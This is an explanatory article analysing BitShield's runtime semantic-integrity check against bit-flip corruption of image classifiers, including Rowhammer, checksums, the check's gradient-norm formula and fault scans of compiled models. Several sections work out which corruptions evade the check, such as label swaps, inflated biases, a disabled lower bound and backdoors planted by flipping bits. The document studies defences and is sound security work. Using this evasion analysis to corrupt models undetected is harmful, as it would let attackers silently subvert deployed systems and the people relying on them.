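# Runtime semantic-integrity checks for neural networks: what corruption they detect and what they miss

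## What can be corrupted in a running neural network, and how it can be checked

A semantic-integrity check tests at runtime whether a neural network is making decisions much as it did on its training data. It measures some aspect of how the network reaches each decision and raises an alarm when the measurement falls outside the recorded range. Its purpose is to catch corruption, meaning an accidental or malicious change to the learned numbers or program instructions of a network already in service. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that BitShield, the best-developed example, stopped 97.51% of the attacks they simulated against it. How to interpret that figure depends on which parts of a network can be corrupted and what kind of trace the corruption leaves.

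### Weights and code

A small classifier that reads handwritten digits takes a grid of pixel brightnesses as input and produces ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9. It computes them through a series of layers. Chen and colleagues write a layer as y = A(W, x), where x is the layer's input, W is the set of weights (the numbers learned in training), A is the operation that combines the two, and y is the output passed to the next layer. Typically, A multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. A change to W or A can alter y even when the image stays the same.

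Weight corruption changes a stored number. Suppose a weight is 0.5, stored in the usual 32-bit format. Flipping its least significant bit changes it to about 0.50000006, which will alter the result for hardly any image. Flipping one of the bits that set its magnitude can change it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the product of that weight and its input is then far larger than every other term in the sum.

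Code corruption changes the instructions that carry out A but not the weights. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, gives a toy example. A program slides a two-by-two window of weights over a three-by-three image, multiplying and adding. One flipped bit makes the innermost loop stop after its first pass, so the program never reaches the right-hand column of the window. The prediction changes from 1 to 0 if the only non-zero weight is in that column, but stays the same if the weights are spread across the whole window. The harm from a damaged instruction therefore depends partly on the weights it uses.

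Gongye and Fei observe in *One Flip Away from Chaos* that most earlier research dealt only with the weights. One reason is how researchers usually run their networks.

### Frameworks and compiled models

A framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow reads a high-level description of the network, works out the sequence of operations, and calls separate libraries for the heavy arithmetic. A deep-learning compiler does most of this once, before the network runs. It translates the description into an intermediate form, merges and rearranges operations to suit the processor, and produces machine code. The resulting compiled model is a standalone program that no longer needs the framework. BitShield works with TVM, an open-source compiler that the Apache Software Foundation maintains.

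A TVM file stores the instructions in one section and the weights in another. (Glow, a compiler from Meta, keeps the weights in a separate file.) In a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, LeNet, a small network much like the digit reader above, had about 3,200 weights and a compiled file of 78 to 90 kilobytes, of which 18 to 25 were instructions. ResNet50, a larger image classifier, had 23.5 million weights and a file of up to 90.7 megabytes, of which less than 216 kilobytes were instructions. A defence that guards only the weights of such a model leaves all of its instructions unprotected, even though it covers nearly the whole file.

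Code corruption can also affect networks run inside frameworks, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a danger unique to compiled models. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped a single bit in a compiled library that does matrix arithmetic for the mainstream frameworks. Accuracy consistently fell to the level of guessing across four kinds of network and four image datasets. A compiled model differs in that the code section of its file holds the network's own structure and the instructions of any defence the compiler has added.

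### How bits flip

A bit flip is a change of one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Cosmic rays and alpha particles can cause flips by accident when they disturb a memory cell. Attackers can cause them deliberately, for instance with a laser beam if they have access to the hardware, or with software alone through an attack called Rowhammer. Main memory holds each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and because the charge leaks away, the memory has to refresh every cell at least once every 64 milliseconds. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that repeated access to one row of cells makes some cells in nearby rows leak faster, so that they lose their value before the next refresh. They produced such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules, including every module from 2012 and 2013. A program can therefore change data that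 it has no permission to access. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) finds that existing models of the device still do not account for all the major observations. Researchers have since extended the attack to graphics processors, the subject of *GPUHammer* (2025). Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, describes one called GPUThor that casts doubt on error-correcting memory, the remedy that Nvidia had recommended. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, notes that there are no reports of Rowhammer being used outside research.

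### Checking the bits and checking the decision

Secure boot and load-time verification keep inauthentic programs from loading, but memory corruption remains a concern afterwards, as Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes point out in *SoK*. Their survey covers programming errors that let an attacker tamper with a running program. Rowhammer can corrupt memory after loading even when the program has no such error, so a defence against it has to keep working while the network runs.

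One way is to test whether the stored bits have changed. Before deployment, the defender computes a checksum, a short number derived from the data, and at runtime the program recomputes it and compares the results. The simplest checksum is a sum. For stored values of 12, 7 and 30, it is 49. If a bit flip turns the 7 into a 5, the sum becomes 47 and the check detects the change. But two flips that turn the 12 into 13 and the 7 into 6 leave the sum at 49, so the check misses them. Adler-32, the checksum that BitShield uses for its code, also depends on the position of each byte, which makes such misses less likely.

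A checksum detects changes in the region it covers but doesn't measure their effect on the model's output. The flip that turned 0.5 into 0.50000006 produces a mismatch just as the catastrophic one does. A checksum also misses changes outside its region, so a checksum of the weights still matches after an instruction has changed. In a compiled model, the comparison is itself code, which a bit flip can disable.

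The other way is to test whether the network still decides as it did on its training data. The defender runs the training images through the intact network, measures each decision, and records the normal range. At runtime the check takes the same measurement for each new image. Chen and colleagues argue that a successful attack, whichever bits it flips and however the attacker found them, causes a wrong prediction for some input, and that an abnormal decision process produces that prediction. They conclude that a defender who monitors the decision process doesn't need a list of possible attacks.

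Checking a network's decision has an advantage over defences that start from the attacker's methods. Many of those defences protect the places where a known procedure would search for bits useful to an attacker, but an attacker with a different procedure can pick other places. A single check on the decision can also detect corruption in both the weights and the code. The network's owner can add it without retraining, which matters when training was expensive or somebody else did it.

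A wrong prediction does imply that something in the computation changed, but the check measures only a summary of that computation, and the summary may stay within its normal range even when the prediction changes. Chen and colleagues claim only that detection is highly probable, and experiments are needed to determine how probable. The check also has no correct answer to compare against, so an unusual but legitimate image may produce the same reading as a damaged network. A checksum avoids this problem because it matches for any image as long as the data it covers is intact.

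### Probabilities and gradients

The measurement begins with the classifier's output. The last layer gives each class i a raw score zᵢ, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier gives three digits scores of 4, 1 and 0, softmax first takes the exponentials of the scores, which are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. It then divides each by their total to get probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The probabilities add up to 1 for any ordinary set of scores, including scores from a damaged network. A corrupted classifier can therefore still give confident-looking answers, so the top probability alone is a poor indicator of whether the network is corrupted.

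A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the rate at which a chosen quantity changes when that weight changes and the others stay fixed. For example, if a pixel of brightness 0.5 is multiplied by a weight w and added to a sum, raising w by 0.01 raises the sum by 0.005, so the gradient of the sum with respect to w is 0.5. In training, the chosen quantity is the network's error, and the training program repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. BitShield's check, the semantic integrity guard (SIG), instead uses the gradient of the distance between the network's answer and a random guess. The size of this gradient serves as a rough signature of the decision. It depends on the weights, the computation and the image, so it can change if the weights or the computation are corrupted, or if the image is unusual.

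### Measures of success and failure

A false alarm is an alarm on a legitimate input while the model is intact. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden, because corruption is rare and there are many inputs. At a rate of 0.2%, a service that classifies a million images a day would raise 2,000 false alarms in that time. The rate also depends on which inputs count as legitimate. Chen and colleagues count only alarms on test images from the dataset they trained the network on as false alarms, and call alarms on images from other datasets "mis-flags".

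The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal undetected. In the BitShield tests, an attack succeeds if it lowers accuracy by at least 3% without setting off an alarm or crashing the program, since the operators would notice a crash. For a digit reader that starts at 98.5% accuracy, this means about three more mistakes in every hundred images.

The mitigation rate is 100% minus the attack success rate, so it includes every failed attack, detected or not. If 25 out of 1,000 attacks succeed, the mitigation rate is 97.5%, but some of the other 975 may have failed because they did too little damage or because the attacker found no usable bit. Chen and colleagues use "detection" and "mitigation" interchangeably, which makes the difference easy to miss.

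How well a check works also depends on the attacker. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses corruptions to avoid it. The simulated attackers in the BitShield tests know the network's structure, its weights and the details of the defence, and the one that targets weights avoids the bits that most influence SIG's measurement. Many real attackers would know less, but they may not need to know much, at least when there is no defence. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues severely damaged unprotected compiled models knowing only their structure. Tests against adaptive attackers are still more informative than other tests, in which a defence can look strong merely because nobody tried to evade it. However, they cover only the evasions that the experimenters thought of.

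### Corrupted models and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is crafted to make an intact network give a wrong answer. It leaves the weights and code unchanged, so every checksum still matches and the network handles the next ordinary image as usual. Corruption damages the network itself, so even ordinary images can get wrong answers. According to a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, adversarial inputs exploit the algorithm, one crafted input at a time, while bit flips exploit its implementation and can corrupt the answers to almost all normal inputs. In the library attack of Li and colleagues, the damage lasts until somebody restarts the system.

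A running network also holds the temporary results that each layer passes to the next, and a bit can flip there too. The network overwrites these results with every new image, so an attacker would have to repeat the flip each time. Chen and colleagues exclude such attacks for that reason. This is reasonable for Rowhammer, which is slow and takes a lot of effort, but harder to justify for accidental faults, which can hit temporary values as well as stored ones and spoil a single answer without lasting damage.

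Lasting damage may not show on every image. A backdoor, for example, makes the network give an answer chosen by the attacker when a particular trigger appears in the input, and behave normally otherwise. Li, Meng and colleagues report in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping one bit is enough to plant a backdoor in a deployed network. Because the altered weight is always present, a checksum of the weights can expose it before any trigger arrives. A semantic check examines one input at a time, so it has nothing abnormal to measure until someone presents the trigger, unless the backdoor also disturbs how the network handles ordinary images.

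## How the check is built from training data, and what its formula can and cannot detect

SIG gives each decision a single score and raises an alarm if the score lies outside a range taken from the training images. Calculating the score by hand, which is practical for a small classifier, shows that it depends on only two properties of a decision. Some corruption therefore changes the score enormously and some doesn't change it at all.

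### From a decision to a score

Chen and colleagues justify using gradients by pointing out that training uses them to turn a network that can only guess into one that decides well. They reason that the reverse path, from the trained network's answer to a random guess, should also characterise the decision.

The answer is y, the list of probabilities from softmax. The guess is a list of the same length, u, in which every class has the same probability, or 0.1 if there are ten classes. SIG measures the distance between them with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

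D(u, y) = Σᵢ uᵢ ln(uᵢ / yᵢ)

Suppose the digit reader gives one digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. The likely digit contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.91), or −0.22, and the other nine together contribute 0.9 × ln(0.1/0.01), or 2.07, so the divergence is 1.85. If all ten digits had a probability of 0.1, the divergence would be 0.

SIG then computes the gradient of this divergence with respect to the weights. The usual method, backpropagation, starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. Continuing to the first layer takes about as much computation as running the network a second time, so Chen and colleagues use only the last layer's gradient. Their exploratory tests suggested that this was enough.

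The last layer of a ten-class ResNet50 connects 2,048 inputs to ten outputs, so it has 20,480 weights, and the gradient for this layer has one entry for each. SIG adds up the absolute values of these entries to get the decision's score. This sum is the ℓ₁-norm of the gradient g, written ‖g‖₁.

### From the training images to the bounds

The defender records the lowest, average and highest scores of the training images, Gmin, Gavg and Gmax. Images in service will be more varied than those in the training set, so SIG widens the range at both ends by a factor e:

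L = Gmin − e(Gavg − Gmin)

U = Gmax + e(Gmax − Gavg)

Chen and colleagues set e to 0.3 in their main experiments. If the training scores run from 20 to 90 with an average of 60, the lower bound is 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 8 and the upper bound is 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 99. SIG treats a decision as normal if its score is between 8 and 99, inclusive.

A more thorough check would estimate how common each gradient was in training and flag the rare ones. Chen and colleagues rejected this as too slow for models that have to answer quickly, and they describe the range as a lightweight approximation of it. The range check can't distinguish two decisions with very different gradients if the gradients have the same total. It also accepts scores that fall in gaps in the training data. If all the training scores were either between 20 and 30 or between 80 and 90, a score of 55 would pass.

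The bounds also depend heavily on the most extreme training images. If one odd image scored 300 and the average stayed near 60, the upper bound would rise from 99 to 372. A defender could instead set the range to cover, say, 99.9% of the training images, but before any widening, about one normal image in a thousand would set off an alarm.

### The score as a product

For the last layer, the score has a simple closed form. Chen and colleagues don't give it, but it follows from their definition. Let h be the list of numbers that the last layer receives from the layer before it, usually called features. The raw score for class i is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant bᵢ, called the bias:

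zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ + bᵢ

Softmax makes ln yᵢ equal to zᵢ − ln Σₖ exp(zₖ). Substituting this into the divergence gives

D = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ) − Σᵢ uᵢzᵢ + a constant

When zᵢ rises slightly, the first term grows at the rate yᵢ and the second reduces the total at the rate uᵢ. The slope of D with respect to zᵢ is therefore yᵢ − uᵢ. Raising the weight wᵢⱼ raises zᵢ at the rate hⱼ, so the gradient entry for that weight is (yᵢ − uᵢ)hⱼ. Adding up the sizes of all the entries gives

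‖g‖₁ = Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢ − uᵢ| |hⱼ| = ‖y − u‖₁ × ‖h‖₁

The first factor measures how far the answer is from a uniform guess, and the second is the total size of the features.

Suppose the last layer in the example receives two features, 30 and 10, so ‖h‖₁ is 40. For the leading digit, y − u is 0.81, and the two gradient entries are 24.3 and 8.1. For each of the other nine digits, y − u is −0.09, and the entries are −2.7 and −0.9. The absolute values add up to 32.4 for the leading digit and 32.4 for the other nine combined, or 64.8 in total. The product 1.62 × 40 gives the same score, which is well within the bounds of 8 and 99.

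With C classes, the first factor cannot exceed 2(1 − 1/C), which is 1.8 for ten classes and is reached when the network is certain of one digit. The factor falls slowly as confidence drops, and is still 1.6 when the network splits its probability equally between two digits. An image with ‖h‖₁ = 40 would go below the lower bound of 8 only if the factor fell below 0.2. If the other nine digits share the remaining probability equally, the top probability would have to be under 0.2, which is close to a pure guess.

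With more classes, the factor is even less responsive. For 1,000 classes, it is 1.998 if the network is certain and 1.98 if the network splits its probability equally between ten of them. It drops substantially only if much of the probability is spread thinly over hundreds of classes. Otherwise the score is roughly twice ‖h‖₁, so the check mostly tests whether the features have a normal total size.

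These results assume that the uniform guess comes first in D(u, y), as the notation suggests. The KL divergence is not symmetric, and reversing the order would change the example's score from 64.8 to 29.6. In the reversed order, a very confident answer, with a top probability of 0.999 and the same features, would score only 0.7. Many training images would then score near zero, and the lower bound would be of little use. The closed form is based on the definition in the paper, not on the released code. That code is linked from the project's web page, *Artifact for "BitShield"*, and would show which order is used.

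### The same score in GradNorm

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced the same score for a different purpose. Its method, GradNorm, is meant to detect images unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a plant given to a network trained only on animals. Chen and colleagues cite the paper for its use of the KL divergence. The paper also derives the product form for the last layer, so only the application of that form to SIG is new here.

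GradNorm was tested on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using images from four other collections that shared no classes with ImageNet. These unfamiliar images were expected to score lower because the network would be less sure of its answer, and the threshold was set so that 95% of the familiar images passed. On average, GradNorm missed 54.70% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 71.03% for the best earlier method. With a different network, DenseNet-121, GradNorm missed 41.00%.

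In their further experiments, gradients from the last layer alone detected unfamiliar images better than gradients from the whole network, which missed 69.35% of them. This supports SIG's design, which stops after one layer, although the test used unusual images in an intact network, not a damaged one. Adding up the sizes of the gradient entries also worked better than giving extra weight to the largest ones. Detection got worse in bigger models. Tripling the width of a 101-layer network raised the share of unfamiliar images missed from 55.84% to 66.20%.

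Huang and colleagues also used each factor as a score by itself. The size of the features let through 71.00% of the unfamiliar images and the distance from the uniform guess let through 73.18%, both more than the product of the two. Multiplying by the distance couldn't have helped if it had been practically constant, so the network must have spread its probability thinly enough on unfamiliar images to reduce the distance noticeably, even with 1,000 classes.

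GradNorm has one threshold, below which an image counts as unfamiliar. SIG also has an upper bound, because damage can raise or lower a score. Whether unfamiliar images score lower or higher than familiar ones depends on which quantity's gradient is used. When Huang and colleagues measured the distance to the network's own top answer instead of the uniform guess, familiar images had the smaller gradients. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) describes another score of this second type, which rises when the test data drift from the training data.

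SIG's lower bound is also far more permissive than GradNorm's threshold. GradNorm rejects the 5% of familiar images with the lowest scores, while SIG's bound is below the score of every training image. An unfamiliar image that passes GradNorm's test would nearly always pass SIG's lower bound too. This is partly an advantage for an integrity check, because an unusual photograph doesn't mean the network is damaged. But if damage makes a network respond to ordinary images the way an intact network responds to unfamiliar ones, the damaged network will usually pass too.

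### Corruption that moves the score and corruption that does not

The product form lets us work out what SIG would do in particular cases. The table continues the digit-reader example, with ‖h‖₁ = 40 and bounds of 8 and 99. Its scores are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments.

| State of the network | ‖y − u‖₁ | ‖h‖₁ | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.62 | 40 | 64.8 | Normal |
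| Every digit gets a probability of 0.1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | Alarm |
| One feature rises from 30 to 1,000 | 1.8 | 1,010 | 1,818 | Alarm |
| Two digits swap places in the output | 1.62 | 40 | 64.8 | Missed |
| A corrupted bias forces the same answer every time | 1.8 | 40 | 72 | Missed |

A uniform output can arise when the last layer fails. If a damaged instruction makes the layer return before it computes anything, all ten raw scores may stay at zero, and softmax turns them into ten probabilities of 0.1. The first factor is then zero, and so is the score. The score is also zero if an earlier layer fails and sends only zeros to the last one, because the second factor is then zero. The biases alone then determine the output, which may give one class a high probability, but SIG still raises an alarm as long as its lower bound is above zero.

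Very large features trigger the upper bound. The first factor cannot exceed 1.8, so a score above 99 requires ‖h‖₁ above 55. A bit flip that changes a weight from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸ can push the features far beyond that if the weight is in an earlier layer and its input isn't zero. SIG is probably most sensitive to this kind of weight corruption. The table assumes that the enlarged feature creates a large difference between raw scores, which makes the network fully confident of one digit.

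Numbers of this size can also overflow, and the result may then be NaN ("not a number"), the special value computers use for undefined results. Any test of whether NaN is smaller or larger than another number returns false. Chen and colleagues define a decision as normal only when L ≤ ‖g‖₁ ≤ U, so NaN fails the test and triggers the alarm. However, they leave the user to write the comparison. If the user instead writes a check that triggers the alarm when the score is below L or above U, it gives the same result for every ordinary number but accepts NaN.

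The score cannot detect corruption that only swaps the outputs for two classes. Suppose corruption exchanges the outputs for 3 and 8, so the network reads every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3. The list y contains the same ten probabilities in a different order. Since u gives every class the same probability, ‖y − u‖₁ doesn't change. The features don't change either, so the score stays the same for every possible image. If each digit makes up a tenth of the test images, accuracy falls by almost 20 percentage points, far more than the 3% that counts as a successful attack in the BitShield tests.

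SIG would not detect the swap even with tighter bounds, a different way of adding up the gradient, or the gradient for the whole network. The divergence from a uniform guess is the same whatever the order of the classes, so its gradient with respect to any earlier weight is also the same.

A complete swap is unlikely to happen by accident and impractical to cause with Rowhammer. In a ten-class ResNet50, it would mean exchanging two sets of 2,048 weights, each 32 bits long. Changing the instructions that decide where each result is stored could have the same effect with far fewer bit flips, but BitShield also computes checksums of its code, so it doesn't rely on the score alone to detect such changes. In their conference talk, Chen and colleagues say that semantic checks are not enough against code corruption.

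A corrupted bias is a more realistic problem because it involves only one stored number. Suppose the bias for the digit 3 becomes very large. The network then classifies every image as a 3 with near certainty. The first factor rises to 1.8, but it is nearly as high in an intact network that makes a confident prediction. In the example, the score rises from 64.8 to 72, well below the upper bound of 99. SIG would raise an alarm only for images whose features add up to more than 55, and those images would have scored close to the upper bound on the intact network too, if it classified them confidently. This gap matters because a fixed answer is one of the goals that Chen and colleagues attribute to attackers.

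The same reasoning applies to a single weight in the last layer that becomes very large, as long as its feature is positive and the result doesn't overflow. The weight can't affect the features, because they are computed before the last layer. Whether this reasoning holds may depend on how the defender sets up SIG. A figure in the BitShield paper shows SIG attached to the last two layers, which could mean only that it reads h from one and y from the other. If SIG also computed a gradient for the weights of the second-to-last layer, the last layer's weights would enter the calculation directly, and a huge one could be detected. A huge bias would not be detected this way, because biases affect that part of the gradient only through y.

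A checksum over the last layer would catch changes to its stored weights and biases with little computation. In a ten-class ResNet50, it would have to cover 20,490 numbers, less than a thousandth of the network's 23.5 million. The checksum would complement the semantic check, whose score responds to changes in earlier layers mainly through the features, but to changes in the last layer only through a factor that soon reaches its maximum.

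SIG misses swaps and fixed answers because of its particular formula, and other semantic-integrity checks could detect them. For example, a defender could record what the features typically look like for each answer. After a swap, features typical of a 3 would appear with the answer 8, an obvious mismatch.

However, keeping more detail does not guarantee a better monitor. One of the methods that Huang and colleagues compared with GradNorm fits a statistical distribution to the features of each class. It requires the features of the entire training set, which takes a lot of computation for a dataset as large as ImageNet. It also let through 81.69% of the unfamiliar images, considerably more than GradNorm. Huang and colleagues suspect that the method works poorly with so many classes.

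### When the lower bound stops working

The score is a sum of sizes, so it can never be negative. If L is zero or below, no score can fall under it, and SIG is left with only its upper bound. Setting L ≤ 0 and rearranging gives the condition:

Gmin ≤ (e / (1 + e)) × Gavg

At e = 0.3 the fraction is 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. In the example, where the average score is 60, one training image with a score of 13.8 or less is enough to bring L below zero. If the lowest score were 12 instead of 20, L would be 12 − 0.3 × 48 = −2.4. A classifier that failed completely and gave every class the same probability would then score 0 and pass as normal.

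A larger e makes the lower bound more likely to stop working. Chen and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.6 for most cases. At e = 0.6, the bound stops working if the lowest score is 37.5% of the average or less, and at e = 1 this threshold rises to 50%. A defender who raises e to reduce false alarms may therefore disable half of the check without noticing, because a negative bound causes no error and the false-alarm rate can only improve.

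It is unclear whether this happened in any of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, because they don't report the recorded scores. With ten classes, it takes an unusual training image. If typical images had a factor of about 1.7 and this image's features had an average total size, its factor would have to be below 0.4, which corresponds to a top probability of about 0.3 with the rest shared equally among the other nine classes. An image with a higher top probability could still have a low score if its features were small, as might happen with a nearly blank picture. Only one such image is needed, and a large training set has many chances to include one.

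Before deployment, the defender can check whether L is positive and, if it isn't, replace it with a fraction of Gmin, such as Gmin/1.3, which is positive whenever Gmin is. When Gmin is 12, this gives a bound of 9.2, and a uniform output sets off the alarm again. The new bound may cause a few more false alarms on legitimate images that score lower than any training image.

### Quantized models

A quantized model stores its weights, and often its features, as small whole numbers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This saves memory and time, so quantization is common on phones and other small devices. One objection to SIG is that it cannot protect such models because it relies on gradients, which a program cannot compute for a quantized model.

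The premise is reasonable, because a weight that can only be 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and so on cannot change by less than one step. Rounding has the same effect on the results. A small change in a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the slope is zero, and the slope is undefined where the rounded value jumps. Chen and colleagues appear to accept a limit of this kind, since they expect SIG to work with any network whose gradients can be computed, and they left quantized models out of their tests of BitShield.

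The conclusion doesn't follow for the last-layer version of SIG, because its closed form needs only y and h, both of which a quantized model produces whenever it runs. Suppose the model stores features in steps of 0.5. The features 30 and 10 become the whole numbers 60 and 20, which sum to 80, and multiplying by the step size gives ‖h‖₁ = 40. The program can convert the final raw scores into ordinary fractions in the same way and apply softmax to get y. The product is 64.8, as before, and the program computes it without differentiating anything.

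This number is the gradient that a last layer with ordinary weights would have if it received the same features and gave the same answer, so it is no longer strictly a gradient of the quantized model. This doesn't affect the check as long as the defender also records the bounds from the quantized model, because SIG compares each measurement with earlier measurements of the same kind.

A version of SIG that computed gradients back through several layers would need a way to carry them through the rounding steps. Programs that train quantized networks commonly do this by treating rounding as if it had a slope of 1. The resulting gradients are approximate, but the check only needs them to be consistent.

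So the objection is wrong about what a program can compute, but the score may still detect little in a quantized model. Flipping one bit of an ordinary 32-bit weight can multiply the weight by an enormous factor, and SIG most easily detects the extremely large features that result. An 8-bit integer cannot change by nearly as much. With steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 50. Flipping the most significant bit changes it to −78, or −0.78, and flipping the next one changes it to 114, or 1.14. Such changes do less damage individually, but several of them together could lower accuracy while the total size of the features stays close to normal. Many quantized models also cap features at a fixed maximum, which would limit the score further.

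Code corruption can also affect quantized models, and a layer that returned only zeros would score zero whether or not the model was quantized, so the lower bound would probably remain useful. The upper bound would probably detect less corruption, but only tests on quantized models can show how much less.

### What general theory adds

The blind spots above are those of one formula. Two lines of theoretical work examine whether any method can reliably detect a hidden backdoor or recognise unfamiliar data. Both have produced results that seem discouraging for all monitors, but their assumptions differ from SIG's situation in important ways.

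*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers an owner who pays somebody else to train a model. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model using a digital signature scheme, the type of cryptography that proves who wrote a message. The backdoor activates only on inputs that carry a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the trainer's secret key. An owner who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has no practical way to find an input that reveals the backdoor. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve.

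This first result concerns an owner who cannot look inside the model. In a second result, the owner can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data, and still cannot tell that the model has a backdoor. The second result applies to particular training methods based on random features, in which the trainer tampers with the randomness. It does not cover deep networks in general.

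In both cases the adversary acts before the owner has a trustworthy model. A runtime integrity check starts with an intact model and is meant to detect later changes. If bit flips plant a backdoor, a checksum can reveal the altered weights, however hard the backdoor is to detect from the model's answers. The theorems don't rule this out because they concern an owner who never had a clean copy.

Backdoors do matter for a defender who obtains a model from an untrusted source and then installs SIG, because the recorded bounds would describe the model with its backdoor. SIG might still detect an anomaly when the trigger appeared, since it uses the features as well as the output. But a backdoor could evade the check in the same way as the label swap. If the trigger only exchanged two of the output probabilities and left the features unchanged, the score would stay exactly the same.

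The other body of theory concerns when a program can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs after seeing only familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) examines this using learning theory. A problem counts as learnable if, given enough examples, some procedure comes arbitrarily close to the best detector in a chosen set, whatever the data. One theorem covers the seemingly easy case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Under its conditions, detection is learnable only if the set contains every conceivable detector, except possibly the one that calls everything unfamiliar.

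Familiar examples give no information about what unfamiliar ones will be like, and SIG has a version of this problem. Its possible detectors are ranges on a single scale, and the best range depends on the damage. A lower bound of 8 is too loose to catch corruption that lowers scores to 10, while an upper bound much looser than 99 would still catch corruption that raises them to 1,000. The training images don't show which kind to expect, so Chen and colleagues had to choose e by judgement and then test it.

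Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that such detectors work reasonably well in practice. Part of the pessimism comes from requiring that a fixed number of examples be enough for every possible case. When they let the number depend on the case, several of the negative results become positive. They also give concrete procedures for the cases where detection is learnable.

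Even the stricter results have limited relevance to corruption. They concern unfamiliar inputs, which can be practically anything, and they assume that the detector knows nothing about those inputs in advance. A defender protecting a particular model knows its weights and instructions, and the number of possible single bit flips is finite. The defender can simulate such flips before deployment and measure which ones the check detects. The model's internal values also help because they reflect the state of the weights, which the input alone cannot reveal. With enough computing power, the defender could even run an intact copy alongside the model and compare every intermediate result, which would expose any wrong answer caused by corruption of the model. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, which SIG keeps low by reducing a whole decision to one number.

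## Fault scans of compiled models, and how a check can protect its own code

### Flipping every bit of the code

The code section of a compiled model is small enough that researchers can flip each bit in turn and see what happens. Chen and colleagues did this with 13 models to find out what BitShield would have to defend against. Ten were ordinary versions of the image classifiers ResNet50, GoogLeNet and DenseNet121. The researchers had trained each classifier on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes), and had also trained ResNet50 on ImageNet. The other three models were quantized versions for CIFAR10.

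A bit counted as vulnerable if flipping it alone brought the model's accuracy down to the level of a random guess, which is 10% when there are ten classes. On average, 2.88% of the code bits were vulnerable, and each model had between 11,588 and 45,369 of them. Attacks on weights often need more than 20 flips to do the same damage as flipping one of these bits. Vulnerable weight bits tend to be in the first or last few layers, but the vulnerable code bits lay throughout the code section, so guarding a few places there would not help much.

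On average, 80.53% of the vulnerable bits, when flipped, made a model give the same label to most inputs. The share ranged from 45.30% for ResNet50 on ImageNet to 96.91% for the same network on Fashion-MNIST. A model that always gives the same answer can be as accurate as one that guesses at random. For example, a digit classifier that answers 3 to every image is right 10% of the time if each digit makes up a tenth of the test set.

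In an example from Chen and colleagues, one bit flip turns an instruction that copies a number into one that ends the function early. If this happens in the last layer, the layer may return only zeros. Every class then has the same probability, and a program that always breaks ties the same way gives the same answer for every input.

SIG detects this failure as long as its lower bound is above zero, but it can miss a model pinned to one label by a very large bias. The scan recorded labels but not scores, so we can't tell from it how many of the pinned models SIG would have missed. The scan also left out milder damage, and more than 2.88% of the bits may well cause the 3% loss of accuracy that counts as a success in the attack tests.

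### Quantized models in the scan

The table shows the scan results for the three networks trained on CIFAR10, in their ordinary and quantized versions.

| Network | Code bits, ordinary | Vulnerable | Code bits, quantized | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 343,248 | 12,070 (3.52%) | 728,712 | 15,846 (2.17%) |
| GoogLeNet | 972,440 | 28,926 (2.97%) | 1,384,904 | 11,588 (0.84%) |
| DenseNet121 | 1,451,256 | 40,514 (2.79%) | 2,666,280 | 13,944 (0.52%) |

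Chen and colleagues' counts support a weaker claim than their conclusion that quantization makes no notable difference to code corruption. Quantized ResNet50 had more vulnerable bits than the unquantized version, but quantized GoogLeNet had 60% fewer and quantized DenseNet121 had 66% fewer. The percentage of vulnerable bits fell in all three, partly because a quantized model needs extra code to convert between number formats.

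However, quantization does little to protect a model's instructions. Each quantized model still had more than 11,000 bits, any one of which could ruin it if flipped. Quantization helps much more against weight corruption, where earlier research found that attackers needed 2 to 23 times as many flips.

### The companion study

In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen and colleagues scanned 16 compiled models of the same three networks plus LeNet and DCGAN, an image generator. Two of the models were compiled with Glow and the rest with TVM. The paper reports an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per model, but the counts it lists for each model average 16,833. For classifiers, a bit again counted as vulnerable if flipping it reduced the model to guessing, but not if the flip crashed the program.

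In the companion study, 2.00% of the code bits were vulnerable, compared with 2.88% in the BitShield scan. Part of the gap comes from different averaging methods. The 2.00% is the share of vulnerable bits across all the models combined, so models with more code count for more, while the 2.88% is a plain average of 13 percentages. Pooling the bits in the BitShield scan gives 2.34%.

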